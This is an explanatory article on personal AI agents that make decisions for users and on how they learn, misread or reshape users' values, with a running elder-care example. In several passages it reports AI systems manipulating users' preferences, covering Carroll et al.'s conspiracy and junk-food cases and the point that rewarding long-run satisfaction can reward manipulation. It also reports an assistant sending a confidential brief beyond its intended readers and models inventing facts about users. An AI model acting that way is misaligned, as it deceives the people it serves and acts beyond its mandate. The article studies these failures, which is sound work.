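# AI agents that adapt to a user's values, and the risk of building a region's values into their decisions

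## What does it mean for an AI agent to decide on someone's behalf?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as buying a plane ticket, booking a hotel or filing a form, rather than only answering questions. The person it acts for is its user, and many agents now change their behaviour to suit that user, which is called personalisation. Anyone else affected by the agent's choices is a third party, such as a sister who has to meet the user's flight at midnight. A delegated decision is a choice that a person or institution leaves to an agent and that takes effect without their making it themselves.

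Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) give a more formal definition in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length study led from Google DeepMind. They define an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. They deliberately chose "expectations" over "instructions". People expect many things they never say, and an agent that did only what it was literally asked would often surprise its user.

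### Personal agents in late 2026

That study mostly described products that did not exist when it appeared but do now. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026, at first for customers paying $100 a month. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported on 2 December that OpenAI had opened them to its $20 subscribers and to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. The company tracks its agents' progress on chores like booking classes, ordering groceries and getting off mailing lists.

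Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free for most uses. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that it reached more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada within a month and a half. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it books travel, fills in forms, negotiates bills and stores details that a person mentioned only once, so it can check friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. It asks for approval before sending an email or buying something.

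In *Avatar Intelligence*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) grade personal agents from L0 to L3 by how much they decide for the user. At L0, the software automates parts of a task and the person is involved in every decision. At L1, the agent runs longer workflows while the person makes the key choices. At L2, the agent makes routine decisions and the person steps in at a few checkpoints. At L3, the person mainly reviews the agent's work afterwards. The paper places Muse and Dots between L1 and L2, which seems about right. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the technology journalist Casey Newton, mentions that Newton's Dot turned down a radio show's request because it clashed with his schedule. The decision was small and probably what he wanted, but plenty of people would move a meeting to go on the radio. By declining,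 the agent treated his existing schedule as more important than the invitation.

### What an instruction leaves out

The same thing happens in more routine tasks. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, imagine a user who asks for "a better mobile phone contract". The agent retrieves a list from a price-comparison site, selects the best option, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges for the cancellation fee to leave the user's bank account. Nearly all of this is clerical work, but the agent also needs to know what "better" means. A contract can be better because it costs less each month, has a signal in the village where the user's mother lives, or comes from a company that collects less data about its customers. The cheapest one may tie the user in for two years. The request does not rank these considerations, and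 the agent cannot choose a contract without some ranking of them.

Here, a preference is a ranking of particular options, such as one phone contract over another. A value is a general standard that guides many preferences, such as thrift, privacy or loyalty to family. Somebody who values thrift will tend to prefer cheap contracts, flights and hotels, but not always, and the exceptions make people hard to predict. A regional norm is a shared expectation in a country or region about how people should act, whether custom sustains it or the state imposes it. If families in a region normally share one phone contract, that expectation affects which contract is better for a user there. A default is what the agent does when the user has given no guidance. Sorting options by price by default favours thrift, even if the engineer who wrote the default did not intend it to.

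The obvious remedy is to ask the user. Gabriel and Manzini's team describe an assistant that books a restaurant by asking about cuisine, location and timing, checking the calendar for clashes, offering some options, and only then submitting the form. This works well for dinner but less well for a task with forty such choices, because answering forty questions could take the user as much effort as doing the task. Asking too few questions can also cause problems. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* describes a lawyer who tells an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, and the assistant sends it beyond the in-house team, who were the only people meant to see it.

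Wu and colleagues put the cost of asking into a formula. Their Agentic Oversight Index is

AOI = U − λP

where U is the net value the agent delivers (the worth of the result minus the cost of running the agent, squeezed onto a scale from −1 to 1), P is the burden of supervision that falls on the user, and λ is a positive number that sets how heavily the burden counts. With the result held fixed, every extra question lowers the score. A wrong guess lowers it too, through U, so the index favours the agent that guesses correctly over the one that asks. It is a proposal and not an industry standard, but it describes the commercial pressure fairly well. People buy an agent to be rid of chores. Whatever the agent does not ask about, it has to fill in from somewhere else.

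Longer instructions help only up to a point. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that general principles rarely determine how they apply to a concrete case, so somebody or something has to interpret them. It cites findings that the principles conflict or favour no answer in a substantial share of the data developers use to train models to follow them. It is also not obvious which fact about the user should guide the interpretation. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what a person's choices suggest they want), ideal preferences, interests and values, and finds that systems differ significantly depending on which of these they follow. The phone customer's instruction is to switch, but if she has renewed the same contract six years running, her revealed preference might be to stay.

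### The principal-agent problem

In what economists call the principal-agent problem, a principal delegates a task to an agent who knows things the principal does not and may want different things. The agent is traditionally a human being, and the overlap with the term "AI agent" is a coincidence. In the textbook case, a company's managers exercise judgement over the shareholders' assets, and the shareholders cannot properly monitor them. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, notes that legal scholars have begun to analyse AI agents in the same terms, as a matter of unequal information, authority and divided loyalty.

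The part about knowledge mostly carries over to AI. An agent that has compared sixty phone contracts has processed terms its user hasn't read, and she would save no time if she read them all to check its work. The part about wanting is harder to apply, because Gabriel and colleagues expressly do not claim that assistants have beliefs or desires. But training can still leave an agent with a tendency to pursue something other than what its user needs, and the company behind the agent clearly has interests of its own.

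Lange emphasises that the developer controls the agent's behaviour, its memory and the settings that govern how it engages people, and can revise all of them at any time. The user has no access to the training data, the evaluations or the revision process, so she cannot check whether the system works in her interest. Meta's financial interest in its agent, Muse, is fairly visible. Bell (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Meta's chief executive expects the agent to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps do, and Newsroom America reported that he plans to fund it with a cut of transactions. A company with that business model earns nothing when its agent advises the user to make do with what she has.

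That incentive is not evidence that Muse steers anyone towards a purchase, and Meta points to safeguards: the approval step, a full record of what the agent has done and plans to do, and the separation of users' conversations from Meta's advertising systems. These are useful, but a record of actions may not show why one contract ranked above another, and approval covers only the options the agent presents. If the agent shows its user three contracts out of sixty and she picks one, she has still delegated the decision to reject the other fifty-seven.

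### Four parties instead of two

A principal-agent relationship has two parties, but Gabriel and colleagues argue that AI assistants require considering four: the agent, the user, the developer and society, which includes everyone who does not use the assistant. In their account, an assistant is misaligned when it disproportionately favours one of these parties at another's expense, which can happen in six ways. The assistant can favour itself over the user or over society, for instance by manipulating people in pursuit of its own goal. It can also favour the developer over the user or over society. It can favour the user over society, for instance by helping the user dominate other people, or society over the user, by unduly limiting the user's freedom for a collective purpose like national security. They add two simpler failures, in which the user or society is harmed and nobody benefits.

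Two details of this scheme are important for regional norms. First, "developers" include states, which have their own national goals, so the developer and the government may be the same party. Second, the word "disproportionately" permits some favouring, since an assistant that was strictly impartial between its user and everyone else would be little use as an assistant. To determine how much is too much, the study appeals to principles that come out of a fair process of public deliberation, and it allows that these may vary with local customs. This is hard to object to as an ideal, but it gives little help to an agent that has to act where nobody has held the deliberation, or where half the population disagrees with the custom.

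### Care for an ageing father

In a hypothetical case, a woman asks her agent to arrange care for her father, who can no longer manage alone, and adds that she wants to keep him independent. They live in a region where people expect adult children to take in an ageing parent. The agent could draw on four sources of values, and each would lead it to a different decision.

| Source of values | What the agent has to go on | What it would arrange |
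|---|---|---|
| Her instruction | "Keep him independent" | Home help in his own flat |
| Her past choices | A long record of picking services close to her office | A care residence near her work |
| The regional norm | Adult children take a parent in | A move into her home |
| The developer's default | With no other criterion, the lowest price wins | The cheapest service available |

The instruction should surely take priority as a starting point, but "independent" does not settle how many hours of help he gets, whether a stranger may hold his keys, or what happens if he falls at three in the morning. The agent has to fill those gaps, and it can still draw on the other three sources to do so. It could book home help, as she asked, from the cheapest agency, and leave the evenings uncovered because it assumes a daughter will be there. She would see a plan that followed her instruction, even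 though the uncovered evenings reflected the regional norm.

The four-party account describes the dangers here quite well. If the agent moves the father into the user's home against her stated wish, it may have benefited society and harmed her. If it picks the cheapest service because that deal pays the developer best, it has benefited the developer and harmed her. The account fits the father less well. He is not the user, so it counts him as part of society, along with the care workers and the neighbours, although the decision rearranges his life and nobody in the story has asked him what he wants.

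### Two ways in for a regional norm

Suppose the agent does act on the norm. It could have got there by either of two routes.

One way an agent can acquire a region's values is through training, even if nobody chose to build them in. A language model learns from enormous quantities of text, and then from post-training, in which examples and human ratings shape how it behaves. If the text often shows daughters caring for their parents, or if the raters find it natural that a daughter should take her father in, the model can pick up the expectation without anyone writing it down. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines how much room raters have to decide which of two answers is "better", and finds that they settle conflicts between principles implicitly, with very little scrutiny. Gabriel and colleagues point out that raters' preferences may also govern how a model treats people quite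 unlike them, especially when a developer deploys the same model across the world. For example, an agent whose raters grew up where care homes are ordinary could press a care home on a family that finds the idea shameful.

Somebody can also build a preference for family care into the agent deliberately. A company might write into its agent's guidance that family care comes first in a particular region, because it wants to respect local custom or to sell there. A government might require the same thing, perhaps to avoid paying for care homes. This is one form of localisation, the adaptation of a model to one country's language, law, customs or politics.

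From a single decision, the daughter could not tell whether the agent was following a deliberate rule or a norm it had absorbed. The outcome for her father is the same, but the difference affects what people can do about it. Whoever wrote a deliberate rule can defend or withdraw it, and other people can contest its wording if it is published. The 2024 study observes that the principles developers use are often opaque and rest partly on private decisions. Nobody wrote an absorbed norm, and the developer may not know it exists until someone tests the agent on many families and compares the results. A developer who sees those results and ships the agent unchanged has chosen to keep the norm.

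## How does an agent learn and keep track of what a person wants?

If the daughter's agent knew exactly what she wanted for her father, it wouldn't need to rely on a regional norm or a developer's default. How often an agent relies on them depends on how well it does preference tracking, which means recording an estimate of what a user wants and updating it over time.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, survey the methods and describe them as a loop. The agent builds a profile of the user, keeps a memory of past exchanges, uses both to plan each task, and acts. The user's reaction then changes the profile. Some evidence of what the user wants is explicit, such as the instruction "never book me a flight before nine". Other evidence is implicit, and the agent has to infer the preference from behaviour, such as repeatedly cancelling early flights. Explicit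 statements are informative but rare, so developers often rely on implicit evidence.

### Profiles and memory

The simplest method is to let people write down what they want and put that text in front of the model before every task. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has a version of this called saved memories. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes them as details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, such as a name or a dietary preference. The drawback is that the text has to be kept up to date. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT wrote a memory only on a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", and the list tended to go out of date, as that note would by August.

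Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also drawn on past conversations, using a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" to choose what to keep. Someone who once mentioned liking Thai food may get a Thai suggestion when they ask about lunch. Other products use retrieval. The software converts each past exchange into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and later looks up the exchanges closest in meaning to the new request. Some agents instead keep a running file of notes, which the model reads in full each time.

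Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT's progress between 2025 and 2026. Recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These are large gains for one year, but ChatGPT still did not follow the preference in more than a quarter of cases.

An agent can fail to follow a preference because its software doesn't retrieve it, or because the model reads it and does something else. *Leto* (2026) presents a memory system of that name and measures both failures on PrefEval, a test of whether a model follows preferences that came up earlier in a conversation. Leto retrieved the relevant preference in 84% of cases, and the model followed it in 64% of those. Overall accuracy was 60.5%, 16.3 percentage points ahead of the next system.

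Preferences about how to be helped are harder still to learn. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents learn such preferences, including when to ask for confirmation and how much to explain, in *Why Bother Me Again?*. They built four simulated users from characters in *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, renamed them so that a model could not recognise them, and ran each through 99 sessions spread over four fictional months. The users never stated these preferences as settings and revealed them only through their reactions, such as objecting to a reminder they hadn't asked for.

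At the end, an agent picking settings at random would have been right 45.2% of the time. Agents with no memory scored 49.6%, and agents with a file of notes scored 59.2%. The three retrieval systems scored about 50%, so four months of history did not help them. This is because retrieval looks for exchanges on a similar topic, and a complaint about reminders is rarely on the same topic as the next reminder. In one case, the software had stored the user's objection to a reminder, but it retrieved the reminder and not the objection. When the researchers told the agents the right setting, they selected it almost every time. But for the five most difficult settings, which included terse replies and hidden reasoning, only 59% of their replies then followed the setting well.

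Preferences also change. Each simulated user changed five preferences after something went wrong, and Li's team counted how often an agent had the right setting both before and after the change. Agents with the file of notes did so 25.4% of the time, compared with 11.2% for agents with no memory.

### Preferences carried into the wrong context

Some of the simulated users wanted one thing at work and another at home. In 26.9% of those cases, the agent with the file of notes applied the preference from one setting to both. For example, one user asked for one task at a time in a personal session. The agent wrote this down as a general rule and followed it at work, where he wanted his tasks organised together. When preferences differed in this way, the agent got both settings right 14.4% of the time with the file and 21.8% of the time with no memory.

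In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in formal letters. They gave ten language models a stored profile that included preferences such as a humorous tone or a liking for emojis, and had them write to people such as a tax official or a bank's loan officer. All ten models could recall every preference, but they were much worse at leaving out those that didn't suit the letter. One letter, for example, explained a tenant's rental history in the voice of a comedian. GPT-5.2 applied unsuitable preferences in 40.95% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 86.48%.

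Much of this is easy to fix. An instruction to apply only the preferences that suited the task cut the rate of applying unsuitable ones to 12.80% for Gemini and 21.52% for GPT-5.2, and both models still applied nearly all the suitable preferences they had applied before. But Yoon's team had removed every case where people from different cultures might disagree about what was suitable. People across cultures would agree that emojis don't belong in a message to a court clerk, but whether to address a father's doctor by her first name depends on where the family lives.

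The same error can have serious consequences when an agent acts on it. The daughter may pick a gym and a dentist near her office because she works there on weekdays. If the agent therefore puts her father in a care residence near the office, it has recorded her past choices correctly but misunderstood why she made them.

### Personas and clarifying questions

When the record is thin, a developer can have the model act as a described person, such as a thrifty nurse in her forties. This is a persona. The model supplies everything the description leaves out, using whatever it learned in training about people like that. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, review the research and conclude that personas can help in simple tasks, but that models follow them inconsistently, drift into stereotypes, and do particularly badly with uncommon preferences. That last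 weakness is awkward, since people with ordinary tastes need personalisation least. (A nationality can serve as a persona too, and how much it tells an agent about anyone is a large question in itself.)

An agent can instead ask what the person wants, but it first has to notice that it is missing something. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) tested five language models on 30 requests for advice from ten invented people. When the models had no personal information, they made up facts about the user in at most 1% of answers. When they had a memory of the user, they did so in 3.7% to 11.7% of answers, and every model mentioned fewer of the relevant facts it was missing. Having some information about the user seems to have led the models to act as if they knew enough.

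In one test, a 67-year-old user in remission from prostate cancer asked the model for a letter telling his doctor that he would refuse all recommended vaccines. The model, which had his medical history in memory, mentioned the cancer and wrote the letter.

Litvak and Liu's remedy is a form listing six areas of a person's life, including health, money and dependants, and past experience. The software fills in each area or marks it "unknown". With the form added to memory, the same model held back the letter and asked whether his oncologist had given an opinion. Invented facts fell to between 1.7% and 4.0%, and the models detected roughly twice as many gaps. The responses scored about 0.2 points lower for usefulness on a five-point scale, because a question is less immediately useful than an answer. The test is small and the people in it are fictional, but this kind of form would suit the care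 case well, because an entry such as "father's wishes: unknown" would at least prompt the agent to find out.

### What people say and what they choose

Economists contrast revealed preferences with stated preferences, which are what people say they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two as ways of instructing an agent. They had 267 American adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. The participants then made 13 new choices, and the researchers checked how many an agent could predict.

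An agent that knew nothing about the participant, and guessed what people in general would do, was right 65% of the time. With the written instructions it was right 71% of the time, and with the 13 earlier choices, 74%. Two choices helped as much as the instructions if they came from the more revealing questions. Choices were the better guide on average, but neither source improved the agent's predictions much.

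The better method also varied by participant. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Participants could not tell which worked better for them. Where the two agents differed in accuracy, 56% of participants handed their decisions to the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance.

Ellis and Huang think the instructions fell short mainly because people struggle to put their preferences into words. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a description of each participant from the same 13 choices, an agent following it predicted 73%. That supports their explanation, although descriptions written by GPT-5.4 reached only 71%, the same as the human-written ones.

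When a person's written instructions conflicted with her choices, an agent built on Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, and one built on GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang attribute the difference to post-training. If they are right, a company's training methods affect whether an agent gives more weight to a user's stated wishes or to her habits, and she is unlikely to know it.

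Lotteries are also an easy case, because few people are ashamed of how they choose between them. Suppose the daughter tells her agent she wants to see her father every week, but her calendar shows she goes every two months. She might be exaggerating her devotion, or she might sincerely want to go and keep failing. An accuracy score can't tell these cases apart, because it counts whatever people choose as the right answer. An agent that helped her visit more often would therefore score worse than one that left her Sundays free for something else.

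### Turning choices into a score

To learn from choices systematically, developers usually start from the Bradley-Terry rule, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the person picks A half the time. If A is one point ahead, they pick it 73% of the time, and if it is two points ahead, they pick it 88% of the time. The rule allows for inconsistent choices, so a single odd one does not contradict it.

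Standard post-training pools everybody's choices and learns one scoring function for all users. Learning a separate one for each person would take far more data than most people provide. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, take a middle route. They assume that a few shared scoring functions, R₁ to R_B, underlie everybody's preferences, and that people differ only in how much weight they give to each:

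score for this user = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_B R_B

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The method is called "low-rank" because a few shared functions replace a large table of every user's score for every option. Training fits the functions and the weights together on the choices of many people. For a new user, the software keeps the functions fixed and fits only the weights, choosing those that minimise the sum of log(1 + exp(−d)) over the user's choices, where d is the score of the chosen option minus the score of the rejected one.

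In the care case, for example, suppose there are two shared functions, one for cost, which scores cheaper options higher, and one for family closeness. Let w be the daughter's weight on closeness, so 1 − w is her weight on cost. The agent has seen three of her choices. The score columns in the table give the chosen option's score minus the rejected option's score. The final column assumes every value of w was equally likely before she chose anything.

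| What she chose | Cost score | Closeness score | Best-fitting w so far | Chance that closeness outweighs cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct train to her father's birthday dinner, over a cheap coach arriving the next day | −2 | +2 | 1.00 | 72% |
| A cheap phone contract, over a plan shared with her father | +3 | −1 | 0.63 | 59% |
| A holiday flat with a room for him, over a slightly cheaper one without | −1 | +3 | 0.70 | 69% |

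For the train, d = −2(1 − w) + 2w = 4w − 2. A higher w always makes that choice more probable, so the best fit is w = 1, as though she cared only about family. For the phone contract, d = 3 − 4w, so a lower w makes that choice more probable. The best fit to both choices is where 4w − 2 = 3 − 4w, at w = 0.625. Adding the holiday flat, for which d = 4w − 1, raises the best fit to 0.70.

That number is imprecise, because after three choices the range that contains w with 90% probability still runs from 0.19 to 0.96. Suppose the agent has to predict whether she would choose a care home near her own house over a cheaper one further away, with the same score differences as the train. At w = 0.70, it would predict a 69% chance that she chooses the nearer one. At the ends of the range, it would predict 22% or 86%. LoRe as published keeps only the best-fitting weights, so an agent built on it would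 predict 69% with no indication of how uncertain that was. An agent that also kept the range could detect that uncertainty and ask her.

More choices narrow the range, but only if they reflect what the daughter values. Reusens and colleagues set out the textbook model, in which a consumer picks the affordable option with the highest utility, and utility consists of a systematic part plus an unobserved one. If the daughter took the cheap phone contract in a month when she could afford nothing else, that choice is almost no evidence about her weights, and without it the best-fitting w goes back to 1.00. The agent may not know her bank balance, and if it also decides which options she sees, it influences the choices it learns from.

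Behaviour that isn't a deliberate choice is weaker evidence of what a person wants. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) built a test from more than a million logged interactions on Meta's social media, and found that nearly 64% were posts that somebody had scrolled past. A skipped post may mean dislike, or it may mean that the person was interrupted, so the paper never inferred a dislike from one skip. It counted each supporting explicit action, such as a like, as one point and each implicit one as half a point, and accepted a long-term preference only at 20 points of explicit evidence or 50 of implicit. Three choices about trains, phones and holidays would fall far short of that standard.

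The shared functions may also miss something a user cares about. If the daughter cares most about whether the carers speak her father's first language, and no shared function responds to language, no set of weights can represent that preference. The functions come from the people in the training data, so users who resemble those people will get a better fit. Omissions are hard to spot because LoRe's functions have no labels such as "cost" or "closeness".

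LoRe works better than using one function for everybody. Its most realistic test used PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. With fewer than four examples per new user, LoRe predicted which answer the person preferred 71% of the time, compared with 61% for a single shared function. On a set of Reddit summaries, it reached about 66%, even with 50 examples from each new user. It scored over 93% on simulated users, but the researchers had created those users by mixing ten scoring functions in different proportions, which is the structure LoRe assumes. Real people's preferences evidently fit that structure less well. All three tests involved choosing between pieces of text, and none of the choices had consequences.

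### Values from a questionnaire

A developer can ask people about their values directly instead of inferring them from scattered choices. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, use the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed to measure what matters to people in general. Respondents read 57 short descriptions of a person and rate how similar each one is to themselves, from 1 to 6. Averaging the answers gives a score for each of 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and caring for others. The researchers then subtract each person's average, so a positive score means that the value matters more to that person than their values do on average.

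Few requests involve all 19 values. For each request, a language model rates every value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the software multiplies this by the user's score:

s = u × r

It then picks the two values with the highest s. Suppose the daughter scores 1.0 on tradition and 0.7 on security, and the model rates tradition as half relevant to arranging care and security as fully relevant. Then s is 0.5 for tradition and 0.7 for security, so security ranks higher even though she cares more about tradition.

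The researchers steer the answer towards the two chosen values in three ways:

- Prompting names the two values in the model's instructions, along with up to two relevant values that the user cares little about.
- Activation steering changes the model's internal state as it writes. The researchers compare the model's internal activity on texts that express a value with its activity on texts that don't, and add the difference while the model produces its answer.
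- LoRA-DPO trains a small add-on to the model for each value, using pairs of answers, so that the model comes to favour the answer that expresses the value.

The researchers had a language model write 1,501 dilemmas and used some of them to develop these methods. They then tested the methods on dilemmas they had held back, using 132 for each of 152 value profiles. They selected the profiles from a representative survey of 959 Americans. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is small by current standards. In the results below, a match of 1 means the answer ranks the relevant values exactly as the user does, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

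| What the model had | Match with the user's values | Reasoning quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| The selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| The same prompt plus activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| The same prompt plus LoRA-DPO | 0.522 | 3.41 |

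Demographic facts, which personas are usually built from, made almost no difference. Using a few relevant values worked better than using all 19, which is consistent with the trouble models have leaving out irrelevant preferences.

The stronger methods do seem to weaken reasoning, but perhaps by less than the table's scores suggest. Those scores come from another language model acting as judge. When 52 people rated a sample of the answers, the average fell only from 4.10 with no personalisation to 3.88 with LoRA-DPO and the prompt. The benefit may also be smaller than it looks. In a separate check, 51 people rated how strongly answers expressed the targeted values on a six-point scale, and prompting raised the average from 4.44 to 4.62. The difference is real, but most users would struggle to notice it. The researchers did not run this check on the stronger methods.

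The methods worked best for people who put caring and tolerance first, and worst for those who put power, status or wealth first, probably because the underlying model already leans towards caring. Each user has their own scores, but the relevance ratings are the same for everyone. If the model rates tradition as irrelevant to elder care, it won't affect the answer, however much the daughter or people in her region care about it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the same situation can make different values relevant to different people.

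People may describe themselves in a questionnaire as they would like to be, which is a weakness of any stated preference. The experiment also measured advice rather than actions, and an agent that writes warmly about family could still book the cheapest care home.

### Results on whole tasks

Tests of complete systems give a rough idea of how much of this works in practice. On PersonaMem-v3, which covers recommendations, messages and chores across several apps, the best of eight set-ups scored 53.7% overall. The set-ups did fairly well at keeping up with changed preferences, scoring 57% to 80%. But none scored above 12.5% at noticing from a user's calendar and messages that the user was about to make a mistake, such as buying a train ticket to the wrong city.

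*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing delegated decisions. Agents had to order deliveries, arrange visits to shops and restaurants, and book travel for 56 invented users. The users had more than 2,000 preferences between them, which the agents had to work out from old conversations and purchase records. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed about 50% of the tasks on average, and 34% on all four attempts, when it could read the user's entire history. Its average fell to 45% when it had to rely on its own notes, and to 43% with retrieval. Some weaker models did better with notes than with the full history, presumably because they could not handle so much text.

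Agents did worse on tasks that required them to notice missing information and find it. Claude models averaged 27.4 on these tasks, compared with 46.0 on ordinary personalised tasks. Models released since then would probably score higher, although Chen's team found that stronger models improved less here than in coding or mathematics.

Better memory alone would not close the gap. Even when the agents were given each user's true preferences, the best average was only 52.7, because they often failed to act on them. When they ignored or misread what a user liked, they often bought whatever was popular or highly rated, which reflected other people's preferences.

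## Can an agent change the values it is meant to follow?

Preference tracking treats what a person wants as a fact for the agent to find out. But an agent also selects the options its user sees, and people often get used to what they have. An agent that starts with a wrong estimate of what its user wants can therefore collect evidence for that estimate, and may eventually make it true.

### A feedback loop in three rounds

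Suppose the daughter's agent proposes ways of meeting her father's needs each month. In some proposals she does the job herself, such as driving him to the clinic, and in others a paid carer does it. From a balanced list, she would choose each kind half the time. The agent has no record of her choices about this, so it assumes, based on other families in her region, that she would do the job herself 70% of the time. To save her effort in choosing, it has her doing the job in 70% of its proposals.

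Call her taste for doing the job herself t, and the share of such proposals s. A simple extension of the Bradley-Terry rule then gives the share she chooses:

share chosen = ts / (ts + (1 − t)(1 − s))

When t is 0.5, this equals s, so she does the job herself 70% of the time in the first month, as the agent assumed. The agent takes that share as its new estimate and matches the next list to it. Suppose also that habit moves her taste a fifth of the way towards her recent choices.

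| Month | Proposals in which she does the job | How often she chooses them | What she would now choose from a balanced list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 54% |
| 2 | 70% | 73% | 58% |
| 3 | 73% | 79% | 62% |

After three months, the agent's estimate is 79%, and her actual taste has moved from 50% to 62%. Each forecast was fairly close, and every miss suggested that the agent had underestimated her devotion. Without the habit, the estimate would stay at 70% indefinitely, and her choices would seem to confirm it every month.

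A balanced list in the second month would have exposed the error, because she would have done the job herself 54% of the time instead of 73%. But a balanced list contains more proposals that the agent expects her to reject. The one-fifth figure is invented, and real habits may be weaker or work in the opposite direction, since someone who drives to a clinic every week may tire of it.

### Which version of the user should the agent serve?

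If the daughter's taste has moved, the agent could serve the woman who was indifferent in January or the one who prefers to do more in April. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set this problem out formally. Most alignment methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which is a rule that scores each thing the agent might do. Carroll's team let the function change. Their model has an outside situation, s, and a "cognitive state", θ, which covers the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action, a, can alter both:

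(s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with reward R_θ(s, a, s′)

The same action can now receive different scores, depending on which θ is used. If no course of action is best according to every θ the person could reach, the designer has to decide which scores count.

One option is to score each of the system's actions by the preferences the person has at that moment. In the paper's main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he will become a believer who wants more. The first theory he sees scores −100, and each later one scores +100. Over three steps, converting him scores 100 more than not converting him. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks follow something close to this rule.

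Judging everything by the preferences Bob ends up with is worse, because the converted Bob approves even of the step that converted him. In another example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her health worries may work better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food and feeling truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

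Sticking to the initial preferences protects Bob if he starts as a sceptic. If he already believes the theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him, and if he later has doubts it will try to restore his belief. Retraining may not help, since Bob will ask for more of the same if he still believes. Serving initial preferences can also change them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An agent that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step is worth −10 by his new standards.

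The paper considers several solutions. An agent could follow the preferences the user would have developed without it, but then it wouldn't help the user improve on them, and it would still fail Derek. If all influence were banned, the agent would be allowed only to do nothing in most of the examples. An agent that looks only one step ahead will still choose clickbait, which pleases people at first but disappoints them later. Someone could also declare one set of preferences correct, but that requires the value judgement the designers hoped to avoid.

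Their most cautious proposal, "unambiguous desirability", permits a policy only if every version of the person that could arise would rate it at least as highly as having the agent do nothing. A cheaper train to her father's town would probably pass this test, whichever version of the daughter judged it. Turning Bob into a believer fails the test, but so does every other policy in his case except doing nothing.

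Carroll and colleagues also prove a result about agents that score each moment by the preferences the user has at that moment. In their simplified setting, one action changes the user permanently. If the changed user can be more satisfied in the long run than the original user ever could, an agent that plans far enough ahead does best by making the change. The theorem describes the best policy, which a real agent may never find. But it implies that a developer who rewards satisfaction over a long period can reward manipulation without intending to.

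The formalism does not show whether a change in values is good, because the same numbers can describe a very different case. If the example involved physiotherapy that a patient dreads at first and later values, instead of conspiracy theories, most people would want the agent to persist.

### The Anchoring Problem

Carroll's examples assume that the designer knows what Bob wants at every step. In ordinary life, a person's stated values, the values they aspire to and their behaviour often differ, and all three change. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers what this means for AI advisers that try to help people live by their own values. He imagines an adviser that has two models of its user, one of the person she is and one of the person she wants to become, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap between them.

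In the example of the daughter who wishes to see her father every week but doesn't, the adviser suggests a train on Sunday, and she replies that weekly visits don't matter to her. Lang gives three possible explanations. The adviser may have had the wrong model of her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may still hold the value but disown it because she keeps failing to live up to it. Saying she never wanted weekly visits would suggest a faulty model, and saying she no longer wants them would suggest a change of mind. But if she is making excuses, she could say either and believe it.

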